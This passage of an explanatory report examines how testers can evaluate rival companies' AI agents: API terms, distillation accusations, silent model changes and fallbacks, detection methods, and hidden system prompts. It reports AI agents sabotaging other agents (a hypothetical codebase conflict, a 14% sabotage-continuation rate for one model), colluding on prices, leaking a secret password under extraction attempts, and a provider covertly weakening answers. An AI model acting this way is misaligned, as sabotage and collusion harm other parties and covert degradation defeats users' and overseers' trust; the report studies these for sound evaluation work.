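The disagreement over purpose became public on 1 August 2025, when *WIRED* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools. According to *WIRED*'s sources, OpenAI was comparing Claude with its own models at coding and creative writing, and checking Claude's answers to prompts on subjects such as self-harm and defamation. OpenAI could then adjust its own models based on the results.

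Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of the terms. OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that evaluating other companies' systems is "industry standard" and helps improve safety. Wong called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

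Anthropic did not reject that argument. Nulty said Anthropic would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and also described this as standard practice. The two companies therefore agreed that a rival may test Claude. They disagreed about whether OpenAI had also been doing something else, and the public reports don't settle that. Using Claude to write code for a competing product is a much clearer breach than comparing its answers with another model's, but the same account could have been used for both.

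Less than four weeks later, the companies published their joint safety exercise. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the exercise, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hoped that OpenAI's safety researchers would keep their access to Claude. Anthropic could evidently tell a safety project from product work when the two teams had arranged the project in advance.

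Anthropic announced the exception through a spokesperson, and only for OpenAI. Its standard terms still don't exempt benchmarks or safety tests. OpenAI could perhaps treat the statement as the express approval that the terms require. A smaller developer could cite it as evidence of how Anthropic reads its own contract, but could not be sure of the same treatment.

Anthropic had also restricted access for competitive reasons before. In June 2025 it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding company. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. A tester whose tools depend on a rival's model could lose those tools because of a merger it has no part in.

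### Copying by training, and the regional bans

Developers use these clauses to guard against a serious risk, distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and gains part of that model's ability without paying for the research behind it. The company only needs many good answers, which an API provides.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to the US Congress that month.

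A cross-developer test is usually far smaller than the alleged copying campaigns. If the seller had replied ten times in each of Liang and Xu's 1,440 negotiations between leading models, the sellers would have produced 14,400 replies, less than a thousandth of the total that Anthropic reported. But 14,400 is about a tenth of the alleged total for DeepSeek, the smallest campaign, so a thorough test with many pairings could easily reach that scale. A developer that looks only at volume might mistake the test for copying, and developers back the clauses with technical measures against suspected copiers.

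The accusation also matters to testers because, if Moonshot's Kimi models learned partly from Claude's answers, a test that runs Kimi and Claude together, as Andon Labs did, may involve less varied agents than it appears to.

Regional bans restrict access further. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that companies from restricted regions, including China, were still reaching Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic therefore extended its ban to companies more than 50% owned by firms based in those regions, wherever they operate. It cited the risk of distillation and the security risk that authoritarian governments can compel companies under their control to share data. OpenAI also forbids customers to use its services, or offer access to them, outside the countries it supports.

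A researcher in California can download an open Kimi model and pair it with Claude, but the ban means Moonshot cannot lawfully run the same pairing in Beijing. The developers accused of copying would have trouble getting permission anyway, but the ban also excludes Chinese universities and safety institutes that have copied nothing. These institutions could still contribute a Chinese agent to a test run by someone in a supported country. They would depend on that operator for the results, and the operator would need to check whether letting them send messages to Claude during the test counts as providing access.

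### What a breach can cost

A tester who misreads the terms risks a lawsuit and the loss of access. OpenAI's agreement generally stops either side from claiming indirect losses such as lost profits, but OpenAI can claim them from a customer who breaks the restrictions on competing models, reverse engineering or usage limits. A separate cap limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a university laboratory had paid $20,000, OpenAI could normally recover no more than that, even for lost profits. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a developer that planned its breach could owe much more.

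Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and use a similar cap, with no exception for competing products. Both companies can also ask for a court order to stop a breach, and both require customers to cover certain third-party claims that result from a breach.

It is doubtful that a court would fully enforce the no-compete clauses. A software seller can usually enforce its licence because it owns a copyright and can sue anyone who copies without permission. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley (2024) argue that most AI output has no human author and so no copyright, and that the numbers that make up a model probably have none either. That would leave the developer with a claim for breach of contract.

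That claim may also fail, because US copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would create something like a copyright where Congress gave none. A federal court in California applied this principle in 2024 when it dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected X users' public posts. Henderson and Lemley think that clauses against competition are even weaker than clauses against harmful use. They also found that AI developers had suspended accounts to enforce such terms, but that none had sought damages or a court order.

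It is also unclear whether these bans are enforceable under California law, which governs both contracts for most customers outside Europe. California voids agreements that stop people from carrying on a lawful business, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that a restraint between two businesses can be enforced if it is reasonable. Under that test, a ban on using a model's answers to copy it might be enforceable, but a ban on measuring how a competitor's agent treats yours would be harder to defend.

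None of this helps a tester who has already lost access. Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken the no-compete clause, and it can end any contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI may suspend access for several reasons, including violation of the agreement. By the time a court ruled that a clause was void, the developer would probably have retired the model under test. Whether competition law could force a developer to keep selling to a rival is a separate question.

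Government testers are better protected. OpenAI's agreement for US agencies does not let it suspend the service just because an agency has broken the terms. OpenAI must keep performing the contract during a dispute, and the agency does not have to cover third-party claims. OpenAI can still suspend access in a "security emergency", which its standard agreement defines broadly enough to include a credible risk of harm, so an aggressive test might qualify. The no-compete clauses still apply, and Anthropic's terms for US government buyers also contain one. An agency that runs a testbed still needs approval to give participants transcripts for use in their own products.

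### Ways to get permission

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked developers to make two promises to independent researchers. The first is not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows rules for reporting flaws responsibly. The second is to protect researchers' accounts by letting an independent party decide who is a genuine researcher, or at least by giving reasons for suspensions and hearing appeals. Computer security has long had similar arrangements, because researchers who find a flaw need to know that reporting it won't lead to a lawsuit.

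Developers have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found the protection's scope ambiguous. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. The promise to protect accounts has been harder to obtain, although losing an account is the more likely harm.

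A safe harbour would mostly help academics who need to bypass a model's safeguards in their tests. It would do little for a developer that wants to test a competitor's agent, because the proposal covers good-faith outsiders and the developer has a commercial interest. Extending it to competitors would require a rule about how they may use the findings.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run researcher access programmes that give selected researchers free API credits, which lowers the cost of a test. The credits do not change the no-compete clause, and the developer chooses who gets them. A researcher planning to publish a list of cases where Claude broke its promises might reasonably worry about applying to Anthropic.

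A direct agreement between developers is the surest remedy. Anthropic's terms allow for approval, and two rivals arranged it in the 2025 exercise. But every pair has to negotiate separately, so five developers would need ten agreements to test each other's agents, and each new entrant would need one with every existing member. If all five dealt with one neutral operator, they would need only five agreements. Each agreement could allow the operator to run the developer's model against the others, specify who may see the transcripts, and bar everyone from training on them.

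A similar dispute arose in the database industry in 1983, when David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its consent, and other vendors copied it. People in the industry still call these terms DeWitt clauses. They restricted only the publication of results, whereas AI contracts may prevent a rival from running the test but usually don't stop it from publishing.

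The clauses lasted for decades despite some resistance. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security company Network Associates from using a similar ban on publishing reviews of its software. Competition did more to weaken the clauses. In 2021 the data companies Databricks and Snowflake both dropped their bans during a public argument about whose product was faster.

The service terms of Amazon's cloud division let customers, including competitors, benchmark its services and publish the results. In return, they must disclose enough for others to repeat the test, and must let Amazon benchmark their own products even if those products' terms forbid it. A similar clause in AI contracts would suit agents, letting developer A test its agent against B's as long as B could do the same with A's, while the ban on training stayed in force. The disclosure rule would need adjusting for unreleased agents,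 because outsiders couldn't repeat those tests. A could instead give its agent to a neutral operator, or promise to publish the details at launch.

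## How can a tester know which model is answering?

Permission to test a rival's model is of little use if the model changes during the test. A tester addresses each request to a name, such as "claude-fable-5", and cannot see what software replies. The developer may change that software for everyone at any time, and the service may also send individual requests to a different model based on their content. A careful tester can detect many of the changes over time, or at least average them out. Substitution based on content is harder to deal with because it tends to happen in the episodes that a safety tester is looking for.

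### The same name, a different model

Developers sell their models under two kinds of name. A snapshot is one version with a fixed, dated name, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias, such as gpt-4o, points to whichever version is current, so the model behind it can change from one day to the next. A snapshot's name implies that the model will stay the same, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that users have no practical way to verify this.

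Even a snapshot that the provider leaves unchanged fixes only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The replies also depend on the chips and software that run the model, and on how precisely the provider stores each weight. Some providers round the weights to save money, which slightly changes what the model writes. This is called quantisation. The system prompt can change too. Three times in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X got a version with an altered system prompt. xAI, which develops Grok, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

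The concern dates to at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks, although those versions were publicly known to differ.

Old versions also disappear. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a newer model with about twice as many weights. The company announced this in its public changelog, but a tester who hadn't read it would have kept getting normal replies under the old name and ended up with results from two different agents in one data set.

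The best documented case of an unintended change comes from Anthropic. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the systems that serve its models. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Incident notes quoted by Willison (2025) show that one fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more common on 29 August. Another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults degraded 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak.

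In a statement that Willison also quotes, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Claude runs on three different hardware platforms. The denial is plausible, since each platform is another possible source of faults. But an accidental drop in quality would have damaged a tester's data just as much as a deliberate one.

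A 16% fault rate per request can affect most episodes, because an agent makes many requests in each one. If it makes ten, and each has an independent 16% chance of getting a degraded reply, 83% of episodes will contain at least one. If the service keeps each conversation on one server, only 16% of episodes are affected, but every reply in them may be degraded.

Chauvin and colleagues (2025) estimated how often models change by sending the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (each one company's service for one model) and watching for shifts in the replies. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long tournament with ten endpoints has about an even chance of at least one change. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share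 details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The big developers' own services may change less often than this average. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, most of them hosted by companies other than their developers. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation, although the average rate would have produced about six. The closed models that changed included xAI's Grok 4 and the copy of GPT-4o that Microsoft hosts on Azure. The study did not cover Anthropic's or Google's own APIs.

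Their 2026 study found a higher rate, with lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. It focused on cheap endpoints, so the result is weak evidence about the leading commercial models.

### When the content of a request decides who answers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names: Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, for general sale. Fable 5 has additional classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for certain subjects and stop the main model from answering. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead (a fallback) for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation, and the user receives a notice.

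According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two models, what a tester sees depends on how they connect. In the Claude apps, the fallback is automatic and visible. The standard API blocks the request and returns a reason. Customers can opt in to an automatic fallback, which is reported in the data returned with the reply. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back and record the event in the session.

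These notices go to the account holder. A tester who runs Fable 5 through the API can therefore log every fallback, but one who bargains with a supplier's finished agent sees only the agent's messages, and the supplier may not pass the notices on.

Anthropic said that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate can be much higher in a safety test. When Anthropic ran about 440 investigations in which another model tried to draw Fable 5 into misuse, requests fell back to Opus in over half of the transcripts. Fallbacks were also common in ordinary technical work, with 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, hitting a safety refusal and continuing on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, between Opus 4.8 at 82.7% and the unrestricted Mythos 5 at 88%, as one would expect from a mixture of the two. By contrast, no fallbacks occurred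 in Andon Labs' vending machine tests. Fallbacks may therefore be less likely in a price negotiation than in a test where agents share a codebase and a server.

Fable 5 initially answered requests about developing frontier language models itself, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers less useful without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which names three methods: changing the prompt; steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small part of the model. The safeguard covered work such as building the software that trains large models, and enforced the contract ban on using Claude to develop competitors.

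Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations include the rival developers most likely to want a cross-developer test, and the safeguard could have affected a much larger share of their traffic. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, including all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to 30% of their requests. The actual share would be lower if they sent more than 0.1% of the traffic, and they probably send far more.

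Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the covert loss of access "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, like those on cybersecurity.

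In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic also explained why it originally chose an invisible safeguard. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time, while an invisible one can target fewer requests and be ready sooner. The point about probing is sound, because someone who learns immediately that a filter has fired can reword the request until it passes. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the website LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep competitors from building frontier models with Fable 5, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake. The secrecy was particularly bad for testers because a deliberately weakened answer looks the same as an ordinary bad one, whereas a fallback can be shown in a log. The model's name also stayed the same throughout the reversal.

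### How a fallback biases a test of hostile behaviour

Suppose a tester repeats Anthropic's codebase conflict with a Fable 5 agent and a rival developer's agent. In 20 of 100 episodes, the Fable 5 agent starts to sabotage the other agent, for example by writing a script that disables its account. Such a script looks like hacking, so the classifier catches 15 of the 20 attempts. In those 15 episodes, Opus 4.8 takes over, reads the conversation as if it had written Fable 5's part, and completes the sabotage in 3.

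The tester now counts 8 episodes with sabotage, 5 by Fable 5 alone and 3 by the combination, and reports a rate of 8%. A tester who discards every episode with a fallback gets 5 in 85, or 6%. With the default API setting, the agent stops in those 15 episodes and the rate is 5%. All three rates are below Fable 5's own rate of 20%, and running more episodes would not close the gap, because the fallbacks selectively remove hostile episodes.

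The numbers are invented, but evidence supports the direction of the bias. The UK AI Security Institute gave models a partly completed task in which the earlier steps, presented as their own, had already compromised safety research. According to the system card, Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, while Opus 4.8 did so in 1%. A fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would therefore probably make the agent look more peaceful. A different pair of models could produce the opposite bias.

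The switch also makes the rival's results harder to interpret. Its agent has spent half the episode adapting to Fable 5 and must now deal with Opus 4.8. If it retaliates, the tester cannot easily tell which model it was responding to.

How much this matters depends on the question. A company that wants to know what its agent will encounter in practice should test Fable 5 with the fallback on, because its customers and suppliers will use the model that way. A tester studying the behavior of the model itself needs access without the classifiers, which requires an arrangement with the developer. Anthropic tested both versions for its system card. A tester without that access can report a range. In the example, Fable 5 completed the sabotage in 5 episodes and the outcome is unknown in 15 others, so its sabotage rate is between 5% and 20%.

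### How to detect a change

A model's answers vary from run to run, partly because of rounding differences that depend on what else the server is processing, so a tester has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the basic method, which has four steps.

1. Collect a reference. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and asks each one ten times, which gives 250 short replies. In the study, each prompt was the start of a Wikipedia passage that the model had to continue.
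2. Collect new samples later, with the same prompts and the same settings.
3. Compare the two sets. The test lines up pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. It adds the average match within the old set to the average within the new set, then subtracts twice the average match between the sets. If the averages are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.00 = 0.20. If nothing has changed, it should be close to zero.
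4. Set the false alarm rate. The tester mixes all the replies together, splits them at random into two sets and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. This shows how large the result can get by chance. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester declares a change and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The researchers tried this on models they had altered themselves, by quantising them or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With ten replies per prompt, the median power (the chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4%. They then checked 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had released. Some differed from the original as much as a completely different model would. Each audit cost less than $1.

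For Llama, a tester can generate the reference outputs from the published weights. For a closed rival such as GPT or Claude, they have to come from the same API at an earlier date. The test can then show that the model has changed since that date, but not that it was the advertised model at the time.

Newer methods are cheaper or handle harder cases. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method uses log probabilities, which record how likely the model considered each possible next word. These contain much more information than the word itself, so one-word replies are enough. At GPT-4.1's price, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned log probabilities. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute non-public access to some log probabilities, which suggests that ordinary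 customers cannot get them.

Their 2026 method needs only text. It looks for prompts on which two possible first words are almost equally likely. At the model's lowest randomness setting, even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so a word that used to appear half the time vanishes. The researchers found such prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. The method failed where the service hid the model's reasoning, because the first word was then invisible. The researchers also excluded expensive models. It is not known whether the method works on the leading commercial agents.

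Other recent work looks at relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models and might secretly use a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution, where the relay replaces the model on every request, from dilution, where it replaces the model on only a fraction of them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also covers both cases. Anthropic's 2025 faults and Fable 5's fallbacks are closer to dilution, which is much harder to detect because most replies come from the requested model.

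*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses dilution by running a copy of the advertised model and measuring how improbable each reply is under that copy. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the scores of all replies, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the replies that are still unusually improbable. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, *API-TAIL* usually detected it, while the two older tests that the researchers adapted for comparison, including Gao and colleagues' test, detected nothing. However, with ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* almost always missed the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, even when that release answered 10% of requests. The method also needs the model's weights, so it can check a hosted Qwen or Gemma but not Claude or GPT.

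*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) deals with long conversations. The table compares the methods, but the results come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. AUC is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What the tester needs | Size of one check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
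| Gao and colleagues | Text replies | About 250 replies | 77.4% median power with 5% false alarms |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Log probabilities | 10 one-word replies | AUC of 0.915 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | Text replies with minimum randomness | 15 one-word replies | AUC of 0.9 |
| *API-TAIL* | The advertised model's weights | 200 replies | 33% to 100% power against the main substitutes at 10% dilution |
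| Tian | Official access to the advertised model | 4 turns and 16 reference replies | 81% power with 5.6% false alarms |

### What the tests miss

These methods can detect a change only if it affects the requests the tester sends. If a safeguard alters 0.03% of traffic, 250 random requests from that traffic have a 7% chance of including an affected one. Wikipedia passages would never trigger a safeguard against building training software, however often the tester repeats them. A developer could also retrain a model to be more aggressive only when a negotiation is about to fail. Retraining usually changes the model's other responses too. For example, Gao and colleagues could detect a model's extra training on computer code from its Wikipedia continuations. A rule outside the model, such as a classifier, has no detectable effect until something triggers it.

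The opposite approach is to write control prompts that should trigger a safeguard, such as a request to disable another agent's account. This works if the tester already knows what to look for, but before Anthropic published its system card, few outsiders would have thought to check whether Claude got worse at designing chips.

Long interactions cause a different problem. Tian found that when one model replaced another mid-conversation, the substitute picked up the style of the earlier messages. A classifier trained to recognise models by their writing identified DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 97% of the time in its own conversations, but only 72% when it had taken over from Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from Sonnet's developer, detection fell from 87% to 54%. A fallback from one of a developer's models to another is this kind of swap, so a tester who isn't told about it will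 struggle to detect it from the text.

The same model's answers can also change as a conversation gets longer. When asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B usually gave 3 in a new conversation and 7 in a long one. Tests that compared long conversations with new ones therefore raised false alarms. One set of random-number questions flagged genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of long sessions and genuine Gemma in all of them. When Tian used Gao and colleagues' two-sample test this way, it wrongly rejected each of nine models in at least 55% of repetitions.

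Tian's solution is to send the entire conversation up to a chosen turn to the official model several times, then check whether the suspect reply stands out from the official ones. This works well for relays, but it can't detect a change made by the developer itself, because the official replies then come from the changed model too. A tester can adapt the method by saving some half-finished negotiations on the first day, requesting the next message many times, and repeating those requests throughout the test.

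Another option is *KBF* (2026), which asks factual questions near the limit of a model's knowledge and checks whether it makes the same mistakes as before. Tian's smaller version of the method caught 97% of substitutes after a hand-over and wrongly flagged 3% of honest sessions. KBF's questions also look more like ordinary use than the more obvious test questions, 98% of which a simple filter could recognise. A dishonest relay could use such a filter to send just those questions to the genuine model.

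### An update in the middle of a tournament

A tester wants to know whether developer B's selling agent breaks its agreements more often with A's buying agent or with C's. The tester has ten days and can run 40 episodes a day. The obvious plan is to run 200 episodes with A's buyer on days 1 to 5 and 200 with C's on days 6 to 10.

B updates its model on the night after day 5. The old version broke 10% of its agreements and the new one breaks 20%, and both treat the two buyers the same. The table shows the expected results if the tester follows this plan and runs 20 episodes with each buyer every day in random order.

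| Plan | Buyer | Broken before the update | Broken after the update | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer at a time | A | 20 of 200 | None run | 10% |
| One buyer at a time | C | None run | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Both buyers every day | A | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 15% |
| Both buyers every day | C | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 15% |

When the tester runs one buyer at a time, B's agent seems to cheat C twice as often as it cheats A. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 tries, so the tester would probably publish it. Mixing the order of the buyers removes the false difference at no extra cost, and also protects against slower drifts and faults that come and go.

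The remaining problem is that 15% describes neither version of B's model. To detect the update, the tester can send the same 25 control prompts ten times each every morning and compare the replies with those from day 1. At the power that Gao and colleagues measured, the tester has a 77% chance of noticing the update on day 6, and further chances on later days. The tester can then split the data at that point and report 10% before and 20% after. With a 5% false alarm rate, nine daily comparisons would have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold of about 0.5%, and more replies to keep the same power.

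Neither precaution solves every problem. If the new version treats A's buyer worse than C's, the overall rates mix two different patterns, and each half of the data may be too small to tell them apart. The baseline self-pairings must also run on the same days, or the update will affect only one side of the comparison. Random order also doesn't help with fallbacks, which depend on an episode's content rather than its date.

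### What would make the model's identity more certain

Pinning a snapshot is free, and testers should do it wherever the developer offers one. OpenAI's record in the 2025 monitoring suggests that snapshots are reasonably stable. But pinning would not have protected anyone from Anthropic's serving faults, and the developer can still change the classifiers around a pinned model. Pinning doesn't guarantee access either. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after the launch, then restored it. Once a developer retires a snapshot, nobody outside the company can repeat tests that used it.

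Finished agents are even harder to pin to one version, because the scaffold changes as well as the model. According to Goldman, developers complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code in ways that reduced its performance.

Notices of change would take developers little effort and would help most with planned updates. Chauvin and colleagues used Together AI's changelog to confirm one of the eight changes they detected in 2026. Such disclosure is not standard. Only two of the nine companies whose Llama services Gao and colleagues audited in 2024 disclosed that they had altered the model's output to save resources. The most useful notice for a tester would be a code, returned with every reply, that identifies the weights, the serving software and the safeguards in use. Fable 5's API already reports fallbacks in a similar way. Testers would still have to trust the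 company to report honestly, and a company cannot announce a fault it hasn't found, as with Anthropic's faults of 2025, which went undetected for weeks.

With cryptographic proof, a tester would not need to trust the developer. The developer would publish a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights that reveals nothing about them. Each reply would come with a proof that those weights produced it. Such a proof would have exposed the steering vectors in Fable 5's original safeguard, because they change the calculation. It would have exposed the altered prompts only if it also covered the full input.

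Proving which model produced a reply can require a lot of computation. Chauvin and colleagues report that a method called zkLLM takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. An agent may need hundreds of replies in one episode. A lighter method, TOPLOC, avoids most of this computation but still requires the provider's cooperation. In another approach, inference verification, a trusted party repeats the calculation with the same random choices and checks that the words match. *DiFR* (2025) shows how to do this despite small rounding differences between machines. However, the checker needs the model's weights, which a developer might show to a government institute but would not give to a competitor. Proof is therefore unlikely to help ordinary testers of closed models soon.

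Testers can be sure which model is answering if they run an open-weight model on their own machines. Renting a hosted copy doesn't give the same certainty, as the 34 changes to hosted open models show. A downloaded model can stay the same for years, and anyone can repeat the experiment with it, but it may behave differently from the closed rival it stands in for. Gao and colleagues compared the outputs of 13 models and found that models from the same family were usually more alike than models of the same size. That makes an open model from the rival's developer the natural substitute. However, some generations of GPT models differed widely from each other, and the study compared continuations of Wikipedia text, which don't show whether two models would behave similarly in a price war.

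A frozen open model is more useful as a fixed opponent than as a substitute for the rival. Alongside the main tournament, the tester could run a few episodes every day in which B's seller negotiates with the same downloaded buyer. The buyer cannot have changed, so if B's seller starts to break more agreements with it, the cause must lie on B's side. Unlike a set of short prompts, these control episodes would also cover long negotiations, where the behaviour under test appears.

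## What if the rival agent's instructions are unknown?

A tester who knows which model a rival agent uses may still not know what instructions its owner has given it. The supplier's selling agent might have been told to protect a long relationship with the valve manufacturer, or to clear a warehouse by Friday, and the same model could bargain very differently in the two cases. The tester can't read those instructions, but can run the test with a range of plausible ones and measure how much the results change.

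### Who instructs an agent

A deployed agent takes instructions from several parties. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists safety policies, guidance from the business that builds the product, requests from users, and information found online. In the valve example, developer B trains its model to behave in certain ways and may add its own instructions. The supplier, which deploys the agent, writes a system prompt with its prices and discount policy. The user, a sales manager, adds the day's request. The agent then reads the manufacturer's messages, which should carry the least authority.

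A tester who uses the bare API gets only one of these layers, B's training. If the rival agent is B's own consumer app, the tester also lacks B's instructions for that app. The API is not always bare, either. xAI, for example, has added its own short prompts in front of requests to its Grok models.

The scaffold, memory and tools are usually hidden as well, and they can matter as much as the prompt. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices as the only seller in a market. When the agent could keep notes between rounds, it settled on the most profitable price in all 12 runs. When the researchers erased the notes, it did so in 6 of 12. The format of the messages also matters. Liang and Xu found that when two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini bargained, the buyer got 41.9% of the surplus if the agents could write freely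 and 51.3% if they could exchange only numbers.

The supplier may also have fine-tuned the model on its own data, in which case the tester's API copy is a different model. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of fine-tuning with a game in which one agent asks for money from another, which holds $100 and has instructions to keep as much as possible. As the agent holding the money, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B gave away 12% of it. After extra training on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant persuades someone, it gave away 84% under the same instructions. Nothing in the training data was hostile, and a company building a sales assistant might well use similar data.

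Some of an agent's goals may come from parties the tester has not thought of. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when their aims shape an agent that is supposed to serve someone else. For instance, a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale might prefer a selling agent that closes deals quickly to one that holds out for a better price.

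### What companies publish

Few developers publish their system prompts. *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that two of eight did. Anthropic has published prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs the changes. xAI publishes prompts for Grok on its website and on X, along with the text it adds to API requests. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their leading systems.

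The published prompts are incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt, which some chats use when web search is off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. The prompts also change. The Future of Life Institute counted three updates each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

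These disclosures help a tester who wants to imitate a chat app, but they don't include the prompt for a valve supplier's selling agent. The supplier writes that prompt and has no reason to publish it.

Testers cannot reliably extract the hidden instructions from the agent itself. The Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on the password test in the 2025 exercise. OpenAI also ran a harder test of whether models keep a secret in their instructions, and the Claude models did as well as o3 and o4-mini or slightly better. OpenAI has since released training data meant to make models better at ranking instructions by trust, so extracting instructions from newer models may be even harder.

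Agents do sometimes leak hidden text. In one example from the harder test, Opus 4 recognised in its private reasoning that the user was trying to extract the password, then revealed it anyway. OpenAI knew the password, so it could check the answer. But a tester who gets a page of text from the supplier's agent can't tell whether it is the complete prompt, part of it or something the model made up. Trying to extract the prompt may also break a contract's ban on reverse engineering.

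### How much instructions change behaviour

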